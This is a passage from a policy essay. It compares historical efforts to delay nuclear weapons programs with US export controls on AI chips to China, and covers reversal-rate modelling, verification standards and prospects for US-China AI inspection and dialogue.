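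Governments also differ in how much they want a bomb. Suppose half of them have a reversal rate of 10 percent and the other half will never stop. The average rate is still 5 percent, but ten years of delay now raises the share of programs that end without a weapon from 20 percent to 39 percent, compared with 53 percent in the simple model. Once most of the persuadable governments have given up, further delay mostly postpones programs like Pakistan's.

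The length of the delay is also fixed in the model. A state that loses one route to fissile material may find another, as Pakistan did after the French sale collapsed, so $D$ should count only the time still lost after the switch. A provoked government may also spend more and finish sooner. Saddam's program grew enormously after the raid on Osirak, and lowering only his reversal rate in the model would leave out that growth.

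Other omissions make delay look less useful than it is. Setbacks can raise the reversal rate by making a leader doubt his scientists, which seems to have happened to Park. If ten years of delay also doubled the rate to 10 percent, the chance of the program ending first would be 78 percent.

The model counts a program as finished the first time its leaders stop. By that standard, Taiwan would have counted as a success in 1976 and again in 1977. If stopped programs had even a 2 percent chance of resuming each year, about a third of them would start again within twenty years.

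### When a stop counts as prevention

A program has ended when nobody in power is trying to build a weapon and nobody has orders or money to do so. The country may still be able to build one, and that ability can grow after the program ends, as South Korea's did. Libya lost both its program and nearly all of its ability within a few months, while Brazil gave up its program's military purpose but kept the centrifuges.

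South Korea shows why the ability to build a nuclear weapon should be distinguished from a program to build one. Under its current agreement with the United States, it cannot enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel without American consent, and its government is seeking the right to do both, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). An American official now sees "opportunities for collaboration" on both, Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reported. In November 2026, South Korea's arms procurement agency also approved a plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, though the country has not yet secured fuel for them, according to Bahk's *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026). If all this goes ahead, South Korea will have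 more of the plants and skills that a weapon requires than Park ever had, but it still won't have a weapons program unless someone decides to start one.

A case should count as prevention even if the country keeps the ability to build a weapon. If Mattiacci and Jones are right about latency, requiring that ability to disappear would exclude many of the stops that are easiest to achieve. But a promise to stop should not be enough. Since nobody can be certain that a program will never resume, the definition needs to specify how long it must stay stopped before outsiders can reasonably treat it as ended.

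Taiwan's case suggests that a stop should last more than ten years before it counts as prevention. Under a ten-year rule, its promise of September 1976 would have counted in 1986, a year after General Hau ordered his scientists to get within months of a weapon. Fifteen years is a more sensible threshold, and the period should include at least one change of leader, because a stop that depends on one ruler may end with him. The original reason for wanting the bomb should also have returned at least once during that time. This happened to Park in 1977, when Carter's withdrawal plan gave him a reason to restart the warhead work, but he restarted only the missiles. Fifteen years is a judgement, and a country that had been very close to a weapon might need longer.

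The inspections have to cover work that a government has not declared. Under ordinary safeguards for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors concentrated on declared plants until they uncovered Iraq's secret program in 1991. In 1995 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

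With the protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion", which Hiroshima for Peace explains as a finding of no diversion of declared material, no misuse of declared plants, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. In 2024 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states. For another 61 states with the protocol, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It also confirmed that the items under inspection in Pakistan remained in peaceful use, but Pakistan's agreement covers only particular items and excludes its weapons plants.

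A stop should therefore count as prevention if it has lasted fifteen years under comprehensive safeguards, and if by the end of that time the IAEA has been able to draw the broader conclusion or inspectors have had equivalent access. Damage to a country's plants cannot replace this verification. In a joint statement published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments said that Iran had kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites for a year. The IAEA could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Even if Iran had stopped all enrichment, outsiders could not have confirmed it.

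South Korea's weapons program has been stopped for more than fifteen years, whether one counts from 1976 or 1981. But its scientists carried out undeclared experiments as late as 2000, which *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* calls less worrying than Iran's violations but still significant. Inspectors could not have confirmed the stop before South Korea disclosed those experiments in 2004. Taiwan and Libya have also passed fifteen years and changed leaders, and both lost their most important equipment when their programs stopped. South Africa has a long record of inspected disarmament, but it is a case of rollback.

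Argentina and Brazil meet the time requirement but not the inspection requirement, because neither has accepted the Additional Protocol. There is little reason to suspect either of secret work. In August 2026, however, a Brazilian presidential candidate, Renan Santos, said on television that the country needed nuclear weapons to become one of the world's five leading powers within thirty years, according to Sampi's *Brasil pode ter bomba nuclear?* (2026). Brazil's constitution and two treaties forbid such weapons. Gallas (2026), in *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*, says Brazil has no bomb because of the cost and the lack of a foreign threat, but a later government could judge either differently.

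## What the nuclear cases imply for slowing AI rivals

The United States is trying to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by refusing export licences, as it did with the nuclear programs of South Korea and Pakistan. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Most supporters of these controls want the United States to stay ahead, and few expect China to give up AI, so the nuclear cases can test only part of their argument.

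Developers train AI models on large amounts of data, and training the biggest models takes many thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using equipment mainly from five American, Japanese and Dutch firms.

### Chip controls since 2022 and China's own limits

In 2018 American officials began urging the Dutch government to stop the company ASML from selling its most advanced lithography tools, which print circuits on silicon, to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC would otherwise have received its first such tool in 2019. American rules issued in October 2022 covered AI chips and a wider range of chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar rules.

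In the 1970s, American officials had to stop each sale of a reprocessing plant separately. The United States now has a stronger legal tool for chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, explained it on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026). Every advanced chip is made with American technology at some stage, and the United States claims the right to control any chip made that way, whoever designs it.

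The second Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, and in July it allowed them again. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

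On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was also holding the chips back. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company apparently had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

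US treasury secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But the chips in Hong Kong suggest Chinese companies wanted them more than their government did.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

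Two days later a new American rule on remote access took effect. McGuire had pointed out that a Chinese company could legally train a model on American chips by renting them from an American cloud provider. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 18 January 2027, so the details may change.

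### The lag of Chinese models and the delay from controls

Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, though the available estimates measure different things. Two of the estimates cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese companies publish many of the best of these. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, but only on cyber tasks. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, found a gap of 4 months, but it compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council's podcast, puts China 3 to 6 months behind, while McGuire thinks the exact gap is hard to judge.

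A lag is not the same as the delay that the controls caused. The lag compares Chinese companies with American ones, and the delay compares Chinese companies with where they would have been without the controls. Let $L$ be the present lag and $L_0$ the lag there would have been without controls. If the controls did not change the American pace, the delay is

$$D = L - L_0.$$

Chinese companies are now roughly six months behind. If they would have been that far behind without the controls, the controls have caused no delay. If they would have drawn level, the delay is six months, and if they would have been three months ahead, it is nine. So unless Chinese companies would have taken the lead, the controls have delayed their models by no more than the present lag.

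However, the controls may have sped up American progress. AI Frontiers argues that without them, SMIC would have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, with heavy state support, and Western chipmakers would have invested less because they would have expected lower profits. If so, part of the lag comes from faster American progress rather than slower Chinese progress.

The delay to Chinese chipmaking is much longer. American officials expected Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce only 200,000 of them in 2025, while China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. McGuire estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide at most 4 percent of the AI computing power that Nvidia's will. These figures also measure a gap rather than a delay, but AI Frontiers argues that the delay is large by comparing them with what SMIC could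 have done with the lithography tools it was trying to buy. By mid-2025 Chinese chipmakers had gone six years without those tools.

AI Frontiers concludes that the controls had "not seriously slowed" the improvement of Chinese models by then. Chinese companies made up for much of the shortage with imported chips, some of them smuggled. A shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from TSMC, much as A.Q. Khan's buyers had used small firms to get centrifuge parts. Developers also found ways to train good models with fewer chips.

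Another method is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This keeps a follower close to the leader, because each improvement in the leading model also gives the follower better training material. A follower can therefore be only slightly behind even with a severe shortage of chips. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

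The best available estimate is that by 2026 the controls had delayed Chinese chipmaking by years and Chinese models by zero to six months. The delay to models could grow. McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt more as training requires more computing power. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may lack the computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it many chips. DeepSeek's founder has also said that his main problem is the chip bans, not money.

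### The reversal-rate model applied to AI

Suppose a rival is one year from some dangerous capability, and there is a 5 percent chance per year that its leaders will give up the attempt. The model used for nuclear programs then gives these results for different lengths of delay:

| Reversal rate per year | No delay | Six months of delay | Two years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
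| 5% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 25.9% | 45.1% |

At 5 percent, six months of delay adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that the leaders stop in time, and two years adds about 9. If the controls have delayed Chinese models by half a year at most, that delay has raised this chance only slightly.

The rate of reversal for AI is unknown, because no country with leading AI companies has given up advanced AI, while the nuclear record has at least a few reversals from which to guess. The controls may also have lowered the rate by making AI a matter of national pride and security in Beijing. With one year of work left, a six-month delay is worse than doing nothing if the rate falls from 5 percent a year to below 3.3.

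The model also assumes one program with one set of leaders. If five companies work separately and each has a 7.2 percent chance of giving up in time, the chance that all five do is about two in a million. Only a decision that binds all of them, such as a law, would make them all likely to stop. Stopping a company that is slightly ahead of the others would do little, because its engineers could move to a competitor.

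The "one year of work left" is harder to define for AI than it was for a bomb. A nuclear program has an obvious finish line because a first weapon immediately changes what a state can threaten, but rivals in AI don't agree on where the finish line is. Some people in American laboratories thought they would reach it when AI systems could improve themselves without much human help. Mallaby recalls the head of a major laboratory telling him, two or three years earlier, that the United States only had to slow China for three or four years and "we're done". Mallaby now thinks this was too simple, because companies still have to fit AI into workplaces, where contracts, security and customers' consent take time. If he is right, the race has many partial finish lines, and delaying a rival before one of them may not decide who reaches the others first.

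### Dependence on suppliers and protectors

The nuclear reversals depended on conditions that are mostly weaker in China than they were in South Korea or Libya. China does depend on foreign suppliers, which AI Frontiers counts as a success of the controls because Chinese companies cannot get enough chips at home and still want American ones. But a threat to cut off supplies works only until the supplier carries it out, as the United States found after it cut off South Africa's fuel. Now that Nvidia's shipments have stopped, the United States can threaten China mainly with tighter controls on equipment and rented computing power.

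Selling the H200 might have restored some of that leverage, because the United States could later cut off a country that had built its AI industry on American chips. The Chinese government seems to have seen this danger. For the sake of independence, it limited imports and urged companies to use Chinese processors, even though this meant giving up computing power that the United States was willing to sell.

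China also needs no American protection, and it can retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended, until late November 2026, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which American industry needs. An economist quoted in the article advises Beijing not to reimpose its controls on rare earths, because that would end the trade truce. Still, the United States has to consider how China might retaliate, a concern it hardly had when it threatened South Korea.

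Rival companies within one country are easier to influence. They buy from the same few chip suppliers, and McGuire says all the American ones report a shortage of computing power. Their government can also bind them all by law. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests limits on the computing power available for training, together with checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. It proposes these measures against adversaries, but they would be easier to enforce on companies at home.

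### Demand, competence and changes of leader

Weak demand for the weapons made several nuclear reversals possible. De Klerk, for example, saw South Africa's bombs as a liability. AI, by contrast, earns money and has many civil uses. A government that gave it up would lose better software, research tools and factories as well as a military advantage. Mallaby adds that Chinese leaders instinctively favour technology because they associate it with the growth that lifted their country out of failure.

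Companies have equally strong reasons to continue, because their investors expect returns and their customers can go elsewhere. A government or company might still give up one dangerous use of AI. Brazil kept its enrichment plants when it renounced nuclear explosives, and a promise not to build a particular kind of system would be easier to accept than a promise to stop building AI.

Organisational failure is also unlikely to make China stop. South Korea's weapons laboratory and Libya's scientists had little progress to show their rulers, while Chinese companies have produced models close to the best in the world. However, according to media reports cited by AI Frontiers, as much as 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle, and state-owned firms had run many data centres badly. The controls may even have added to this waste by persuading these firms that they ought to own AI chips.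 But Libya had only one program, whereas China's AI work is spread across separate organisations, so a badly run data centre in one province does not stop an engineer at Alibaba.

A change of leader would probably matter less in China than it did in South Africa or Brazil. Xi Jinping is 73, and nobody can predict when he will leave office or who will succeed him, but his successor would have the same commercial reasons to develop AI and face the same rivalry with the United States. Pakistan is a closer parallel because its fear of India persisted through several changes of government.

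Shifting priorities in Washington are a more immediate concern for the controls. In less than two years, the American government blocked the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 and then tightened the rules on remote access. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington among the pressures on relations with China. The United States also lost interest in stopping Pakistan's nuclear program when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A plan for ten years of delay has to survive several changes of this kind.

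A company's leadership can change in a week. Nvidia announced the end of chip shipments to China just after its board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of those sales. The company did not say that the two events were connected. Huang's departure ended his influence on sales, but Nvidia and its customers were still interested in AI.

### Decisive time or faster self-reliance

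The best argument for the controls is that they can succeed without making China give up. McGuire says officials expected AI to become much more powerful as developers used more computing power, though some, including him, saw this as a strong possibility, not a certainty. A large American lead would then be valuable in cyber defence, war and the economy, and if the expectation proved wrong, the controls would have cost little. He thinks China could not offset a lead of 18 to 24 months by putting AI to use faster. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the same argument more bluntly when he welcomed the November rule, saying in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

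This argument is more convincing about chips than about models. The controls are four years old, and Chinese companies are still within months of the frontier. McGuire replies that loopholes weakened the policy and that it was always supposed to take effect gradually. Both points are reasonable, but they make the policy hard to judge, since its supporters can cite a small effect so far as a reason for better enforcement or more patience.

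Opponents answer that a rival under restrictions learns to do without imports. Argentina and Brazil built their own enrichment plants under American export restrictions. Chatham House describes Chinese laboratories adapting in the same way, and warns that people will find a way around "any single point of control". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the controls exclude American sellers from the largest chip market without stopping their Chinese competitors. It cites as evidence a model that the Chinese company Zhipu built with Huawei's chips.

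The nuclear parallel is weaker than it looks. The basic centrifuge that Kemp studied stayed the same while ordinary industries caught up with it, but AI chips keep improving, so a country that learns to make last year's chip is still behind. According to McGuire, Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply that the gap will grow to seventeen times in two years.

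However, developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, so a given level of AI takes fewer chips each year. Controls can still work for a long time if the danger lies in having the very best system, because the level a rival must reach keeps rising. But if the danger lies in reaching some fixed level, such as a model that can help an amateur attack a power grid, the number of chips required will fall until a country with mediocre chips can get there. The controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to keeping a particular capability out of China permanently. Algorithms also spread through papers, published models and people who change jobs, and customs inspections can't stop that.

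It is also uncertain how much of China's push for self-reliance the controls caused. The push continued when the United States offered to sell the H200, which suggests that lifting the controls now would not reverse it. But China might have invested less if the controls had never existed.

A Brookings commentary said in February 2026 that the value of controls depends on how soon AI greatly surpasses people at all intellectual tasks, a level known as superintelligence. If superintelligence were close and required chips that only the United States had, a delay of a few years could give American companies a permanent advantage. The commentary argued that progress had levelled off, so the lost sales mattered more. Models released since then have made that premise outdated, but the conditional argument is still useful. By the same reasoning, rapid progress strengthens the case for strict controls.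 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman drew that conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026.

New restrictions on chips would probably have the most effect if the critical period came a few years from now, when the chips already in China had aged and Chinese factories still could not replace them. If superintelligence were only a year away, the restrictions would have little effect, because Chinese companies would already own or rent most of the chips they were going to use. If it were fifteen years away, China would have time to develop its own chipmaking equipment.

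### A nonproliferation policy for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a policy modelled more directly on nuclear weapons policy. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and want governments to track them and stop smuggling. They would also protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. These measures are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. They expect deterrence to restrain the United States and China, since each could sabotage an AI project that threatened to give the other dominance.

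Advanced chips are comparable to fissile material in some respects, since they are physical objects that few factories can make and a large project needs a great many of them. But Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn objected in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology with many ordinary uses, which makes it much harder to restrict than a weapon. A thief can also steal model weights by copying them, so nothing goes missing as it would if plutonium were stolen.

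Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the sabotage proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) as a poor equivalent of nuclear deterrence that could lead to escalation. The Israeli raid on Osirak supports their caution, since it may have set off Iraq's secret weapons program. Sabotaging a known data centre could likewise push a government to spread its work over many hidden ones.

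Mallaby thinks the United States made a mistake by treating China as the main threat in 2022. It could have invited China to help control how AI spread to everyone else, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb, but a government under a chip embargo has little reason to cooperate. He worries most about powerful open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can switch the models off during an attack. After recent conversations in China, he believes people there take the risks seriously.

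McGuire answers that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than keeping a large lead. In his view, Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and they would not have cooperated in good faith. But he thinks the two countries could share some safety measures. During the Cold War, American officials quietly worked with the Soviets on locks that prevent anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon.

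Neither man can test his view of what China would have done in 2022. The nuclear record partly supports each. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly restricted the nuclear market while they were enemies, so rivalry does not rule out a common interest in stopping others. But both already had large arsenals, and restricting third countries did not require either to fall behind the other.

### Using the time without expecting China to stop

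Delaying China's AI development can be worthwhile even if China never gives it up. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months testing and securing a new system without losing the lead, provided Chinese companies do not speed up in the meantime. The delay improves safety only if American companies use the time this way. If they use all of it to build more powerful models, they gain a commercial advantage but no additional safety.

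A delay can also make an agreement easier to reach. American export controls delayed Pakistan's nuclear program, but the United States never used that time to address Pakistan's fear of India. For AI, using the time would mean working out tests, inspection methods and common rules while the controls hold. Researchers might also find better ways to make powerful systems reliable, which would help no matter who built them.

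Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants rivals to slow down together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for "an extra year or two" and called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on pace within the industry, and international cooperation. His best argument is that a company or country that slows down alone may give the lead to a less careful one, while a general slowdown gives everyone time without anyone losing their position.

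A general slowdown would also hold companies in their current places, which favors those near the front. Chinese leaders could see an American request to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind, especially while the chip controls remain. A longer American lead gives the United States more room to slow down but gives China less reason to trust the offer. China might accept if the bargain included chips, as South Korea accepted when reactors were at stake, but supporters of the controls would object that the United States would be giving up its main advantage in exchange for a promise.

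Any such promise would also have to survive the next crisis, unlike Libya's bargain with the West. An agreement would require less trust if each side could detect cheating early and resume its own work quickly. But keeping the ability to resume is a form of hedging, with the same danger that a later government will use it.

### What mutual inspection would need

Two governments that wanted to limit AI development would first have to agree on what to count. By November 2026 the United States had chosen a unit for its rule on remote access, which adds up the processing power of linked data centres so that a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. A treaty could cap training in a similar way. The negotiators would have to lower the cap from time to time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

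Inspectors would then need a list of all the advanced chips in each country, just as inspectors in South Africa had to account for the uranium that entered its enrichment plant. They could compare what the factories had made and sold with what they found in data centres. The 2 million chips that Huawei's supplier obtained from TSMC show how large an error could be. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, according to Chatham House. This could help inspectors count the chips, though China is unlikely to trust a tracking system that the United States designed to enforce an embargo.

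Checking what the chips do would be harder. A data centre could answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, using the same hardware. An inspector would have to see enough of the work to tell which it was doing, but not enough to steal the model. Brazil's refusal to show its centrifuges at Resende caused a long dispute over a machine that changed little from year to year, while AI companies have secrets that lose their value within months. Monitoring equipment that reports only the type and size of a computation might help, if both sides could check that nobody had tampered with it.

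Argentina and Brazil solved part of the problem by sending inspectors to each other's plants through a joint agency, ABACC, and a joint body could do the same for data centres. But neither country seriously expected the other to build a bomb, while American and Chinese inspectors would work for governments that spy on each other's companies. They would also need some right to look for undeclared sites, which ABACC lacks. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but many small ones connected by a network would be harder to spot.

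Inspecting companies within one country mostly depends on law and political will. A government can demand records, send auditors, and punish companies that hide their work. The evaluators that Amodei proposes could provide some of this access before any law requires it, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. But a company can withdraw its permission for voluntary inspections, so they are more like informal visits than the safeguards Taiwan accepted in the 1970s.

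The current test between governments is the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides would meet by November. They will also set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government calls it "AI". This difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty to limit superintelligence would need a shared definition of the term.

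The talks began as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session, and the governments planned the next for 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

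After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Neither has publicly offered to open its data centres to the other. Argentina and Brazil also began without inspections, exchanging experts in 1980, and it took eleven years and new governments in both countries before they created ABACC, their joint inspection agency.
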